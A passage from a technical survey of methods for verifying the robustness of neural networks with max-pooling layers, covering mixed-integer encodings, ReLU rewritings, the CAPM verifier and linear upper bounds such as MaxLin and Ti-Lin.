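| All subset inequalities | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1 |

The middle column matters once the solver branches. If the network is safe only when y stays below 3, as in the earlier example, the solver can complete the proof with one split using the improved constants, because the upper bound on y is 2.5 in both cases. It needs a second split with either of the two older sets of constants.

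### Finding a violated inequality without listing them all

A verifier could write out all 16 inequalities for a 2×2 window, but a 3×3 window has 512, and the general family grows much faster. The solver can instead start with the improved big-M constraints, solve the linear program, and add only inequalities that the solution violates. Each added inequality is called a cut, and the search for one is called separation.

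Proposition 11 makes the search fast. All the inequalities bound the same y, so the most violated one has the smallest right-hand side. That side is a sum with one term per input, and each term can be minimized separately. For each input, the solver takes the smaller of x_i − l_i(1 − δ_i) and u_i δ_i, and puts x_i in S if it takes the first. With four inputs, it finds the best of the 16 subsets in four comparisons.

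At the corner (0, 1, 0), the improved big-M constraints allow y = 2.14 with δ_1 ≈ 0.286, δ_2 ≈ 0.714 and δ_3 = 0. The two candidates are 0 and 1.43 for x_1, 0.714 and 2.14 for x_2, and both 0 for x_3. Taking the smaller candidate for each input puts x_1 and x_2 in S and gives the smallest possible right-hand side, 0.714, which is well below the current y. Since the candidates for x_3 are equal, it can be included in S or left out. Including it gives the inequality for all three inputs, and adding this one cut lowers y to 1.

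For general affine functions, the solver picks one of the d functions for each variable v_j. There are d^m possible assignments, but Anderson and colleagues show that the search takes time proportional to m × d once the solver has sorted the coefficients.

### Ideal for two functions, hereditarily sharp for more

The full family is ideal when d = 2, which covers every ReLU and every window with two inputs left. For d > 2, Anderson and colleagues prove only that it is hereditarily sharp.

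In the three-input example window, let x = (0, 1.5, 1), y = 1.5 (the true maximum), δ_1 = 0.2 and δ_2 = δ_3 = 0.4. These values satisfy every constraint, since the smallest right-hand side in the family is 0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. But they are not an average of 0-1 solutions. In such an average, δ_1 = 0.2 would mean that x_1 is the maximum in solutions with 20% of the total weight. Since x_1 cannot go below 0 and averages 0, it would have to be 0 in every solution, and x_2, which is at least 1, would always exceed it. The relaxation must therefore have a fractional corner.

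With only x_1 and x_2 in the window, the constraints force δ_1 to be 0 when x_1 = 0. The inequality for S = {1, 2} is y ≤ x_1 + x_2 − 1 + δ_2. Since y ≥ x_2 and δ_1 = 1 − δ_2, this gives δ_1 ≤ x_1. A third input adds its own term to the right-hand side, which allows δ_1 to be positive even when x_1 = 0.

The fractional values do not loosen the bound on y, because the encoding is still sharp. But they can waste time, since the solver may branch on a fractional δ_1 without tightening that bound.

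An ideal encoding exists for any number of inputs if we accept more variables. It splits each x_i into one part for each possible winner, x_i = Σ_k x_i^k, with l_i δ_k ≤ x_i^k ≤ u_i δ_k. It requires x_k^k ≥ x_i^k, so that input k has the largest of the parts for winner k, and sets y = Σ_k x_k^k. A 2×2 window needs 16 parts, so a layer of 1,152 windows needs 18,432. Anderson and colleagues call this the extended formulation. They repeat specialists' common observation that such encodings run slower than their tightness would suggest, probably because the block structure makes many linear-programming solutions degenerate.

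### Pooling and convolution as one unit

The encodings so far let each window input take any value in its range, regardless of the others. In a network, these inputs are outputs of a convolution, and neighbouring outputs depend on many of the same pixels. Proposition 10 can use this dependence if the f_i are the convolution outputs and the v_j are the variables before the convolution. D_ik is then the largest difference between two outputs for the *same* v, whereas u_k − l_i may combine a high value of one output with a low value of another even if the two values never occur together.

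Suppose v_1 and v_2 range over [0, 1], and a window has the two inputs x_1 = 4v_1 + v_2 and x_2 = 4v_1 + 1 − v_2. Each input ranges over [0, 5], so the constants computed from the input bounds are 5. At v_1 = v_2 = ½ both inputs equal 2.5, and the LP relaxation allows y = 5. But x_1 − x_2 = 2v_2 − 1 is at most 1 in absolute value, so constants of 1 suffice, and they lower the upper limit on y at this point to 3. No convex relaxation that uses only the input bounds can give a limit below 5 there.

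A ReLU between the convolution and the pooling layer does not prevent this. The largest of four ReLU outputs equals max(0, x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4), so convolution, ReLU and 2×2 pooling together are a maximum of five affine functions. The combined unit needs five 0-1 variables, compared with eight for four ReLUs and a separate pooling window, but it has far more inequalities. With a 5×5 filter that moves one pixel at a time over a single input channel, the window depends on a 6×6 patch, which allows up to 5^36, or about 10^25, assignments of inputs to functions. Separation remains practical because it chooses a function for each of the 36 inputs separately.

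Sometimes the verifier has information about the earlier variables beyond their ranges. Anderson and colleagues give a version of the big-M constraints for this case, in which a linear program computes the best constant for each ordered pair of functions over only the region where the winning function is the maximum. They consider this potentially viable for pooling because the windows are small. A 2×2 window has 12 ordered pairs and a 3×3 window has 72.

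The gain from a combined unit is easiest to see in ReLU networks. The big-M encoding is ideal for a ReLU whose input is a single number, but it is weaker with many inputs. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, attributes this weakness to the encoding's constants, which reduce all the individual input ranges to one total. Anderson and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a ReLU is applied to the sum of an even number of inputs, each in [−γ, γ]. If half the inputs are γ and half are −γ, the sum is 0, and the tightest upper bound on the output is also 0. The big-M relaxation allows an output as large as γ/2 times the number of inputs, which is 8 for 16 inputs and γ = 1.

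*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* measured how much this matters without branching, by removing the 0-1 variable from the inequalities and using the result as cuts in a purely linear verifier. On a small convolutional MNIST network with ε = 0.12, the usual linear program verified 242 of the first 1,000 test images, and the version with cuts verified 436. No sound verifier could have certified more than 746, the number of images on which an attack failed. The cuts increased the average time from 23.1 to 55.4 seconds. The improvement was much smaller on a larger network trained to be provably robust, where the count rose from 743 to 771 out of a possible 831.

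The cuts also helped a verifier based on back-substitution. On the small network, they raised its count from 162 to 274, more than the usual linear program achieved, and it took 5.3 seconds on average. All of these networks used ReLUs, and the inequalities were those for d = 2.

### From one unit to the whole network

An ideal encoding of every unit does not make the encoding of the network ideal. Suppose two identical pooling units both receive x_1 and x_2, each in [0, 1], and the next layer computes the difference of their outputs. The true difference is always 0. At x_1 = x_2 = ½, however, the convex hull of a single unit contains every output from 0.5 to 1, so the linear program can assign 1 to one unit and 0.5 to the other, a difference of 0.5. Each unit's encoding is ideal because the unit has only two inputs, but the relaxation has no constraint that forces both units to select the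 same input as the maximum.

According to the survey, an exact description of the whole network would have to cover every combination of its units' cases. Constraints that link several neurons can recover some of the lost precision, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that these relaxations cannot be complete for every network. The solver still has to branch, and only experiments can measure how much a tighter encoding of each unit reduces branching.

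### What the cuts saved in practice

Anderson and colleagues tested the ReLU version on a small MNIST classifier. It has a convolution followed by 676 ReLUs, a second convolution without ReLUs, and a dense layer of 16 ReLUs. They trained it twice, once in the standard way and once with L1 regularisation, which pushes weights towards zero. For each network they drew 100 random test images, each with a random wrong class as the target, and used an l_∞ radius of ε = 0.1. Gurobi ran on one thread with a time limit of 1,800 seconds.

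The times in the table are shifted geometric means, which give less weight to a few very slow runs than an ordinary average does. The gap is the difference between the best solution and the proven bound when the solver stopped.

| Method | Standard training: time (s) | Gap | L1 regularisation: time (s) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174.49 | 0.53% | 9.17 | 0% |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233.49 | 6.03% | 434.72 | 1.80% |
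| Big-M without cuts | 1,800.00 | 125.6% | 1,646.45 | 21.52% |
| Extended formulation | 890.21 | 1.26% | 1,120.14 | 3.00% |

On the standard network, the solver was about seven times faster with the new cuts than with the ordinary big-M encoding and Gurobi's own cuts. This probably understates the advantage, because the big-M runs were cut off at the time limit on 79 of the 100 instances. The extended formulation, which is just as tight for each unit, was about five times slower than the cuts and hit the limit on 19 instances. Solving time therefore depends on the number of variables as well as on tightness.

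On the regularised network the ratio was about 47 to 1. With the cuts, the solver solved all 100 instances in under two minutes each, while with ordinary big-M it solved 70 within the time limit. Bounds alone fixed an average of 73.1% of the ReLUs to one linear piece in advance, compared with 27.8% in the standard network.

In an earlier, shorter version of the paper, Anderson and colleagues also tested a larger network, with two ReLU convolutions of 16 and 32 filters and a dense layer of 100 ReLUs. For this network, they compared bounds instead of solving the problems to completion. After a few rounds of cuts, the linear program's bound nearly matched Gurobi's and took orders of magnitude less time to compute.

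None of these networks has a pooling layer, so the experiments do not measure the effect of the pooling inequalities, and the seven-fold and 47-fold speedups may not carry over to pooling. The ReLU cuts benefit from treating the affine layer and the activation as one unit. A verifier that applies the subset inequalities to the window inputs alone gets a tighter maximum but not the benefit of including the affine layer. However, when only the input bounds are known, the standard encoding of a ReLU is already as tight as possible, while that of a contested window can still be tightened.

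There seems to be no direct comparison for pooling yet. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) cites Anderson and colleagues beside its max-pooling encoding but gives the standard constants, u_max − l_i. *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025) also encodes max-pooling exactly, with a 0-1 selection variable for each input. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) uses faces of the maximum's convex hull, but as upper bounds in a linear program without 0-1 variables. The improved big-M constraints would be the easiest part to test on a pooling network, because they need no separation routine and no more variables or constraints than the standard encoding.

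## Can max-pooling be rewritten as ReLUs?

One ReLU is enough to compute the maximum of two numbers:

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The maximum of two numbers a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b). If a is larger, the ReLU outputs a − b, and adding b gives a; if b is larger, the ReLU outputs 0, which leaves b. This identity lets verifiers that accept only affine layers and ReLUs, as many do, handle max-pooling.

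### A tree of comparisons

Bunel and colleagues extend the identity to whole windows by repeatedly comparing values in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair, as Cheng and colleagues' encoding does. Each comparison eliminates one input, so a window with n inputs needs n − 1 ReLUs. In a balanced tree, these ReLUs form log_2 n levels, rounded up.

The identity adds b after the ReLU, so b must be carried past the ReLU layer unchanged. Some network formats allow a connection that skips a layer. In the others, b can pass through a ReLU of its own, as l + ReLU(b − l), where l is a lower bound on b. Since b − l is never negative, this ReLU always outputs its input unchanged, so the verifier loses no precision and needs no case splits for it.

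| Window | Comparisons | Levels | ReLUs if no connection may skip a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3×3 | 8 | 4 | 19 |

The layer of 1,152 windows counted earlier therefore needs 3,456 comparison ReLUs. Encoding each ReLU with one 0-1 variable takes a third as many variables as Cheng and colleagues' pairwise encoding, which uses 10,368.

The identity holds for all a and b, so the rewritten network computes the same function as the original. Any proof or counterexample carries over, and a complete verifier for ReLU networks is also complete for max-pooling networks. Bunel and colleagues point out that the conversion does not make verification any easier, since it is already NP-hard with ReLUs alone. The benefit is that a verifier can handle the property being checked in the same way as the network. The maximum that combines all the rival classes into one query becomes a few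 more ReLUs, as does any other combination of linear inequalities, which earlier work had to split into separate queries.

### What the triangle relaxation allows

The verifier loses exactness once it relaxes the ReLUs. Suppose the difference d = a − b lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The convex hull of the ReLU's graph is the triangle

r ≥ 0, r ≥ d, r ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l),

where r is the ReLU's output. No convex relaxation of that one ReLU can be tighter, but a window needs several of them in sequence.

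At the midpoint (2.5, 2, 1) of the example window without x_4, we first compare x_1 with x_2. Their difference lies in [−3, 4] and equals 0.5, so the triangle allows r up to 4 × 3.5/7 = 2. The intermediate maximum m can therefore reach 2 + 2 = 4, although its true value is 2.5. We then compare m with x_3. Interval arithmetic places m in [1, 5], so m − x_3 lies in [−1, 5]. With m = 4 the difference is 3, so the triangle allows r up to 5 × 4/6 ≈ 3.33, and y can reach about 4.33.

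Comparing x_2 with x_3 first gives a better result. Their difference lies in [−1, 3] and equals 1 here, so m can reach 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, only 0.5 above its true value of 2. Comparing x_1 with m then allows y = 4.21.

| First comparison | Midpoint (true maximum 2.5) | Corner (0, 1, 0) (true maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x_2 with x_3 | 4.21 | 2.36 |
| x_1 with x_2 | 4.33 | 2.62 |
| x_1 with x_3 | 4.57 | 2.96 |

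The bounds from all three orders exceed the concave envelope, which is 4.0 at the midpoint and 1 at the corner. The excess from the first comparison carries into the second. When x_1 and x_2 are compared first, m is too high by 1.5, and the second triangle passes on five sixths of that error. Comparing x_2 and x_3 first makes m too high by 0.5, of which the second triangle passes on three sevenths. If m had its true value of 2, the second triangle would give exactly 4.0.

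In this window it helps to leave x_1, the input with the widest range, until last. A verifier could try every order, since three inputs allow only 3 trees and four inputs allow 15. It should still remove x_4 beforehand. The balanced tree that pairs x_1 with x_2 and x_3 with x_4 allows y = 4.38.

The same limits apply to a mixed-integer program built from the tree, because Tjeng and Tedrake's encoding of a single ReLU relaxes to the triangle. Their direct encoding of the window allows values up to 4.51 at the midpoint, so two of the orders give a tighter limit and one gives a looser one. The order also affects how much branching the solver needs. With the inputs held at the midpoint, one split on the final comparison lowers the limit to 2.5 if x_1 is left until last, but it takes two splits if x_1 and x_2 are compared first.

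Because the tree makes x_1 − x_2 a unit in the network, the verifier can bound this difference directly by back-substitution, an advantage that these figures leave out. In the earlier window with x_1 = 4v_1 + v_2 and x_2 = 4v_1 + 1 − v_2, back-substitution cancels v_1 and gives the range [−1, 1] for the difference. At v_1 = v_2 = ½, the triangle then allows y up to 3, the same limit that Anderson and colleagues' constants gave.

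### Moving the ReLU behind the pooling layer

In most networks the ReLUs come before the pooling layer, but the order makes no difference to the output. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the largest input also has the largest ReLU:

max(ReLU(x_1), ..., ReLU(x_n)) = ReLU(max(x_1, ..., x_n)).

Pooling before applying the activation reduces the number of activation ReLUs per window from n to one. For a 2×2 window, the total falls from seven ReLUs (four activations and three comparisons) to four (one activation and three comparisons). For the layer of 1,152 windows, it falls from 8,064 to 4,608.

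An exact verifier then has fewer units to split. For a verifier that uses triangle relaxations, the swap can tighten or loosen the bounds. Take two inputs, x_1 in [−1, 3] and x_2 in [−3, 1], at the midpoint (1, −1). The upper bound on the output is 2.0 with the ReLUs first and 2.25 with pooling first. Applying the ReLUs first gives the tighter bound here because they narrow the ranges before the comparison.

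The result reverses when the inputs share variables. Subtracting 2.5 from both inputs in the window with v_1 and v_2 makes each range over [−2.5, 2.5] and equal 0 at v_1 = v_2 = ½. If pooling comes first, the verifier still bounds the difference by 1 and the output by 1.5. If the ReLUs come first, their triangle relaxations lose part of the cancellation, so the difference can reach 1.75 and the output about 2.1. Pooling first therefore looks most useful when neighbouring values depend on the same pixels in much the same way, though a verifier could compute both bounds and keep the smaller.

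### How small can the ReLU network be?

In *The Power of Max Pooling Layer*, Šíma and Cabessa (2025) asked how many ReLUs and how many layers are needed to compute the maximum of n nonnegative numbers. Pooling inputs are nonnegative when they come from a ReLU layer. Šíma and Cabessa wanted to describe max-pooling in the same terms as a convolution, so that a single formula covers the whole network.

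Their main construction is the tree of pairwise comparisons, with connections that skip layers and all weights equal to 1 or −1. For a window of n inputs, it uses n ReLUs, one for each of the n − 1 comparisons and one for the output, and it has one more layer than the tree has levels. A 2×2 window takes four ReLUs in three layers, and a 3×3 window takes nine in five. Earlier constructions, which also covered negative inputs, used 4(2n − 1) ReLUs, or 28 for a 2×2 window.

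Šíma and Cabessa also prove that two layers of ReLUs cannot compute the maximum of three or more numbers. The proof reduces any such network to a linear combination of the x_i and the terms ReLU(x_i − x_j), then lists seven inputs for which no set of coefficients gives the right answer on all seven. A 2×2 window therefore needs at least three layers, which is the number the tree uses.

A second construction avoids the growth in depth. In each round, every value drops by w times the total amount by which the other values exceed it. The largest value stays the same while the rest shrink towards 0, and after r rounds only the largest is left. This takes rn² + n + 1 ReLUs in 2r + 2 layers, provided that

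(w + 1)^r ≥ μ_1/(μ_1 − μ_2),

where μ_1 and μ_2 are the largest and second-largest values. At the midpoint of the example window the right-hand side is 2.5/0.5 = 5, so a single round with w = 4 is enough. As the top two values get closer, w or r has to grow without limit. Numbers stored with a fixed number of bits cannot be arbitrarily close unless they are equal, which is why the construction works on a computer. For 16-bit integers, a network with four layers needs weights of 256, and one with ten layers needs weights of about 3.9.

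This second network is a poor choice for robustness proofs. It uses 21 ReLUs for a 2×2 window even with one round. A verifier normally lets the inputs vary over all real numbers, including near-ties, where the rewritten network can differ from the original. A proof about one therefore need not hold for the other. The tree is exact for all real inputs.

Šíma and Cabessa report that the AppMax method already uses their constructions to replace pooling layers with convolutional layers. AppMax then uses linear programming to estimate how much a network's output can change when its weights use fewer bits to save energy.

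*Benefits of Max Pooling in Neural Networks* (Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret, 2023) studies a class of ReLU-based approximations of max-pooling and shows that their error becomes very small only if they are exponentially wide. This limit cannot apply to ReLU networks in general, because the tree is exact with n ReLUs.

### CAPM: a chain of ReLUs and a dual network

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, built a fast verifier on the ReLU rewriting. The name stands for Convex Adversarial Polytope for Maxpool-based CNN. It compares the inputs one at a time with a running maximum:

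M_0 = 0, and M_j = M_{j−1} + ReLU(x_j − M_{j−1}).

After the last input, M_n is the maximum of the window. The chain can start from 0 because CAPM applies the activation ReLUs before pooling, so no input is negative. A 2×2 window therefore takes eight ReLUs, four for the activations and four for the chain. Running the chain directly on the convolution outputs would take only four, since it would compute the largest of 0 and the inputs.

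CAPM relaxes each of these ReLUs by its triangle. To bound x_j − M_{j−1} from below, Bai and colleagues subtract the upper bound of M_{j−1} from the lower bound of x_j. For the upper bound, they subtract the lower bound of M_{j−1} from the upper bound of x_j. They bound M_j itself using the largest lower bound and the largest upper bound among the inputs so far. They chose this shortcut because bounding every difference through the network would take too long, but it ignores the cancellation between inputs that share pixels.

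In the example window, the chain compares x_1 with x_2 first and gives 4.33 at the midpoint. x_4 does not need to be removed beforehand, because the running maximum M_3 is at least 1, so x_4 − M_3 is always negative and the ReLU outputs 0. The inputs are ordered by their positions in the window, so whether a window gets a good order is a matter of luck.

With triangles in place of all the ReLUs, minimising the score difference d_j is a linear program. CAPM bounds the minimum from below instead of solving the program. It uses the program's dual, a second linear program in which every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound on the minimum of the first. Wong and Kolter showed in 2018 that, for ReLU networks, a single backward pass through the network produces such a solution. Bai and colleagues extend this backward pass, called the *dual network*, to pooling, padding and strides.

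The pass starts at the output with a coefficient of 1 for the true class and −1 for its rival, and carries the coefficients back through the transposed weights. Each ReLU acts on its coefficient according to its range:

- If the ReLU is always off, the coefficient becomes 0.
- If it is always on, the coefficient passes unchanged.
- If it is undecided, a coefficient that calls for an upper bound gets multiplied by u/(u − l), and one that calls for a lower bound by a number α that the verifier may choose between 0 and 1.

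At a pooling window, the coefficient on y splits at each comparison. One part goes to x_j and the rest continues to M_{j−1}. In the example window, if y needs an upper bound and has coefficient 1, then 1/6 goes to x_3, 5/14 to x_2 and 10/21 to x_1. The linear bound that results is

y ≤ (20x_1 + 15x_2 + 7x_3 + 95)/42,

which equals 4.33 at the midpoint. When the pass reaches the pixels, the bound on d_j has the same closed form as in back-substitution. Bai and colleagues give the running time as O(W²NK), where W is the largest layer width, N the number of neurons and K the size of the pooling kernel.

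### How CAPM performed

Bai and colleagues compared CAPM with three verifiers from the ERAN toolbox. DeepZ encloses the values in each layer in a zonotope (a centrally symmetric polytope), DeepPoly gives every unit one linear upper and one linear lower bound, and PRIMA adds constraints that link several units. They added max-pooling layers to three benchmark convolutional networks, convSmall, convMed and convBig, and trained some versions normally and others on adversarial examples, including some from the PGD attack.

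The table gives some of the MNIST results at l_∞ radius ε. Each entry is the number of images verified out of 100, with the average time per image in brackets.

| Network and training | ε | CAPM | DeepZ | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| convSmall, normal | 0.03 | 65 (1.1 s) | 0 (3.8 s) | 40 (9.5 s) | 79 (230 s) |
| convSmall, PGD | 0.04 | 84 (2.0 s) | 0 (3.9 s) | 53 (8.2 s) | 85 (150 s) |
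| convMed, normal | 0.01 | 93 (4.7 s) | 89 (5.9 s) | 95 (11 s) | 96 (15 s) |
| convMed, PGD | 0.04 | 89 (4.6 s) | 15 (5.9 s) | 87 (11 s) | 93 (59 s) |
| convBig, normal | 0.01 | 73 (338 s) | 0 (120 s) | 86 (1,493 s) | 86 (5,560 s) |

Across all nine MNIST settings, CAPM ran about 3 to 200 times faster than PRIMA, but it never verified more images and tied only once. It clearly beat DeepPoly on convSmall, roughly matched it on convMed and fell behind on convBig.

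The CIFAR-10 results favour CAPM far more. On convSmall at ε = 0.0024, it verified 87.5% of the correctly classified images, compared with 26% for PRIMA, 25% for DeepPoly and 1% for DeepZ. On convBig at ε = 0.0006, CAPM was about 40 times faster than PRIMA, which needed 6.5 days for 100 images, and about 20 times faster than DeepPoly, which needed 3 days. Bai and colleagues also report 98% for CAPM, 76% for PRIMA, 73% for DeepPoly and 8% for DeepZ, apparently for this same network and radius. But their plot of verified robustness for convBig shows only CAPM and DeepZ because, they say, PRIMA and DeepPoly took too long.

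### Was the comparison like for like?

The comparison was fair in several respects. All the verifiers in the table ran on the same networks and images, and Bai and colleagues report using one machine for all their experiments. They also checked their PRIMA set-up on published ReLU networks and verified almost the same number of images as the original paper, for example 459 instead of 458 on a CIFAR-10 network. PRIMA ran 1.5 to 3.3 times slower on their hardware than its developers had reported. That check involved no pooling layers, so it gives little evidence of how well ERAN's pooling code worked. For convMed, they reused PRIMA's convSmall settings because its developers had published none for convMed.

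A separate comparison with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound, is much less fair. Bai and colleagues found that its branching took more than 13 GB of GPU memory or more than five minutes per image on pooling networks, and they counted every image that triggered branching as not verified. The test therefore measures only how often α,β-CROWN succeeds without branching. On one normally trained network at ε = 0.03, α,β-CROWN verified 0 images and CAPM verified 66. They did not apply the same time limit to CAPM, which averaged more than five and a half minutes per image on convBig, or to PRIMA, which averaged more than an hour and a half.

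The choice of networks also matters. The most lopsided CIFAR-10 figures above come from convSmall, where the 2×2 pooling windows move by one position at a time and overlap. Usually they move by two, which halves the map's height and width. The comparison also omits CNN-Cert, which handles max-pooling too. With 100 images per setting, a difference such as 84 against 85 is too small to be meaningful.

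Even where the conditions were equal, the results cannot show how much of CAPM's advantage comes from how it bounds the maximum. DeepPoly's upper bound for a contested window is a constant, 5 in the example, while CAPM's chain gives 4.33 at the midpoint. This difference could explain a large gap on networks with many contested windows. But the verifiers also differ in how they relax the activation ReLUs and how they compute the bounds between layers. On the MNIST version of convBig, DeepPoly did better despite its looser constant. Changing only the pooling bound within a single verifier would show how much that bound contributes.

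## Which linear bounds can stand in for the maximum?

Back-substitution needs a linear upper and a linear lower bound for every pooling window. A tree of ReLUs supplies them indirectly, but even the best ordering of the tree allows y = 4.21 at the midpoint of the example window, where a single linear upper bound can limit y to 4.0. Several verifiers therefore bound the maximum in one step. The upper bound is harder to choose, because every input x_i is already a valid lower bound.

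### Upper bounds from 2017 to 2021

The simplest choice is the interval bound y ≤ u_max, where u_max is again the largest upper bound in the window. Because this bound is constant, it stops back-substitution at the window and leaves no variable to cancel against terms from the rest of the network.

Planet, the verifier that Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017, adds a constraint that does depend on the inputs. With l_max for the largest lower bound, it is

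y ≤ l_max + Σ (x_i − l_i).

The bound is sound because, if x_k is the maximum, then y = l_k + (x_k − l_k). Here l_k is at most l_max, x_k − l_k is one of the terms in the sum, and the other terms cannot be negative. In the example window, this is the bound y ≤ x_1 + x_2 + x_3 from the first section, which is looser than the interval bound at the midpoint. The looseness matters less in a linear program, which can include both constraints so that the lower one applies at each point, than in back-substitution, which can use only one.

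Boopathy and colleagues made the slopes depend on the input ranges in CNN-Cert. Write p_i = (x_i − l_i)/(u_i − l_i) for the relative position of x_i in its range, so that p_i is 0 at the lower bound and 1 at the upper bound. Their upper bound is

y ≤ γ + Σ (u_i − γ) p_i,

where γ is the value of the bound when every input is at its lower bound. They first discard every input that can never be the maximum. They then compute

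γ_0 = (Σ u_i/(u_i − l_i) − 1) / Σ 1/(u_i − l_i),

which is the γ for which the slopes add up to 1. If γ_0 lies below l_max they use l_max instead, and if it lies above the smallest upper bound they use that.

Their soundness proof has three cases, but comparing the bound with one input at a time is enough. As x_i goes from l_i to u_i, the expression γ + (u_i − γ)p_i changes linearly from γ to u_i. Since γ is at least l_i, the expression is never below x_i. The remaining terms are nonnegative because γ is at most every u_i, so the full bound is also at least x_i.

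In the example window without x_4, γ_0 is 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08. The smallest upper bound is 2, so γ = 2 and the bound is

y ≤ 0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1.5,

which equals 4.0 at the midpoint, the lowest value possible there. Discarding x_4 beforehand is essential in this method. If x_4 stayed in the window, the smallest upper bound would be 0.5, γ would be 0.5 too, and the formula would give 0.5 at a corner where x_2 = 1. The bound would be unsound.

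CNN-Cert does not always give the lowest possible upper bound at the midpoint. If x_4 ranged over [0, 1.5], any of the four inputs could be the maximum. Then γ would be 1.5 and the bound at the midpoint would be 4.25, although another linear bound could still give 4.0 there. The result is worse when the inputs have equal ranges. With four inputs in [0, 1], γ is 0.75 and the bound at the midpoint is 1.25, although the output can never exceed 1.

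DeepPoly (2019) instead uses the constant u_max as its upper bound for every window without a dominant input. This avoids a sum over the inputs, but the bound is looser than CNN-Cert's at the midpoint of the example window.

3DCertify followed in 2021. It extends DeepPoly to networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds, and it looks for a better upper bound by computing the convex hull of the maximum. It uses the double description method, an algorithm that converts a list of a polytope's corners into a list of its faces. Each upper face of the hull is a sound linear bound that cannot be lowered everywhere at once. For the example window there are three:

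- 0.8x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3, which is 4.5 at the midpoint
- 0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1.5, which is 4.0 at the midpoint
- 0.4x_1 + 3, which is 4.0 at the midpoint

Planet's constraint is not among them, because the first face is at least as low everywhere in the box. Xiao, Chen and colleagues report in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2025) that 3DCertify computes the upper bound each candidate yields and keeps the best. If it did this over the window's input ranges alone, the three candidates would reach 8, 6 and 5, and it would choose 0.4x_1 + 3. The search takes time and has to run again for every contested window.

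### MaxLin and Ti-Lin

MaxLin, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2024, writes down a good face directly. Let x_i and x_j be the inputs with the largest and second-largest upper bounds. If x_i is dominant, the bound is x_i itself. Otherwise it is

y ≤ u_j + (u_i − u_j)(x_i − l_i)/(u_i − l_i).

In the example window, this is the bound 3 + 0.4x_1 from the first section, and the general formula is sound for the same reason. The constant u_j is an upper bound on every input except x_i, and the line from u_j to u_i is an upper bound on x_i because u_j is greater than l_i.

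Xiao and colleagues designed the bound to minimize its largest value. That value is u_i, the smallest possible for a sound bound, because the true maximum reaches u_i. The verifier only needs to find the two largest upper bounds, whereas 3DCertify has to enumerate faces.

Ti-Lin is the method of the 2025 paper. An earlier version had circulated since 2022, which is why the MaxLin paper already compares the two. Its upper bound uses two inputs instead of one. Let x_k be the input with the third-largest upper bound. When there is no dominant input, the theorem in the published version distinguishes three cases, which differ in the constant t:

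- If l_i is the largest lower bound and is at least u_k, then t = l_i.
- If l_j is the largest lower bound and is at least u_k, then t = l_j.
- In every other case t = u_k.

So t is the largest of l_i, l_j and u_k, and all three cases have the form

y ≤ t + (u_i − t) p_i + (u_j − t) p_j.

The soundness proof is the same as before. The right-hand side is at least t, which covers all inputs other than x_i and x_j, and each of those two has a term that rises to its upper bound. In the example window, t = 2 and the bound is 0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1.5, the same as CNN-Cert's. With x_4 in [0, 1.5], the two bounds would differ because Ti-Lin would keep t = 2 and the value 4.0 at the midpoint.

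### One formula for the whole family

Apart from Planet's constraint, all of these upper bounds for a contested window come from a single formula. For any t between l_max and u_max, define

U_t(x) = t + Σ max(0, u_i − t) p_i.

Inputs whose upper bound is at most t contribute nothing to the sum, because the constant already bounds them. The interval bound has t = u_max, MaxLin has t = u_j, Ti-Lin has the t given above and CNN-Cert has t = γ. Every choice is sound by the argument used for CNN-Cert.

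The table shows the family for the example window. The last two columns give the values when all inputs are at their lowest and when all are at their highest.

| Upper bound | t | Midpoint | (0, 1, 0) | (5, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval, DeepPoly: 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| MaxLin: 3 + 0.4x_1 | 3 | 4.0 | 3 | 5 |
| Ti-Lin, CNN-Cert: 0.6x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 2 | 6 |
| Remaining face: 0.8x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 8 |
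| Planet: x_1 + x_2 + x_3 | – | 5.5 | 1 | 10 |
| True maximum | – | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |

A smaller t makes the bound tighter when all the inputs are low and looser when they are all high. Replacing Planet's constraint with U_t for t = l_max can tighten the bound and never loosens it, because the constant is the same and the slopes are never steeper.

The family also describes the entire upper boundary of the convex hull, since the smallest of the values U_t(x) at any point x is the concave envelope of the maximum. To prove this, we need a set of corners of the box that average to x and whose maxima average to U_t(x) for some t. Any concave function above the maximum must then be at least U_t(x) at x.

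We lay arcs of length p_i end to end around a circle of circumference 1, in decreasing order of the inputs' upper bounds. Each point of the circle corresponds to a corner of the box, whose i-th coordinate is u_i if the arc for x_i covers the point and l_i otherwise. The corners average to x because the arc for x_i covers a fraction p_i of the circle. At each corner, the maximum is the upper bound of the first arc laid over that point, or l_max if no arc covers it. We write t for the upper bound of the arc that closes the circle, or for l_max if none does. Each arc laid before the closing one (or every arc, if none closes the circle) contributes p_i u_i to the average of the maximum, and the rest of the circle contributes t times its length, so the average is U_t(x).

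U_t(x) is linear in t between consecutive upper bounds, so its smallest value occurs when t is l_max or one of the upper bounds, and u_max is never needed. A window with n inputs has at most n upper faces, so a 2×2 window has at most four. For a single window, a verifier can list these faces after sorting the upper bounds, without a general convex-hull algorithm.

### The volume criterion

To rank the linear bounds a verifier could use, Xiao and colleagues measure the volume between the upper and the lower bound over the box of possible inputs. They call a pair of linear bounds *neuron-wise tightest* if no other sound pair for the same unit encloses a smaller volume.

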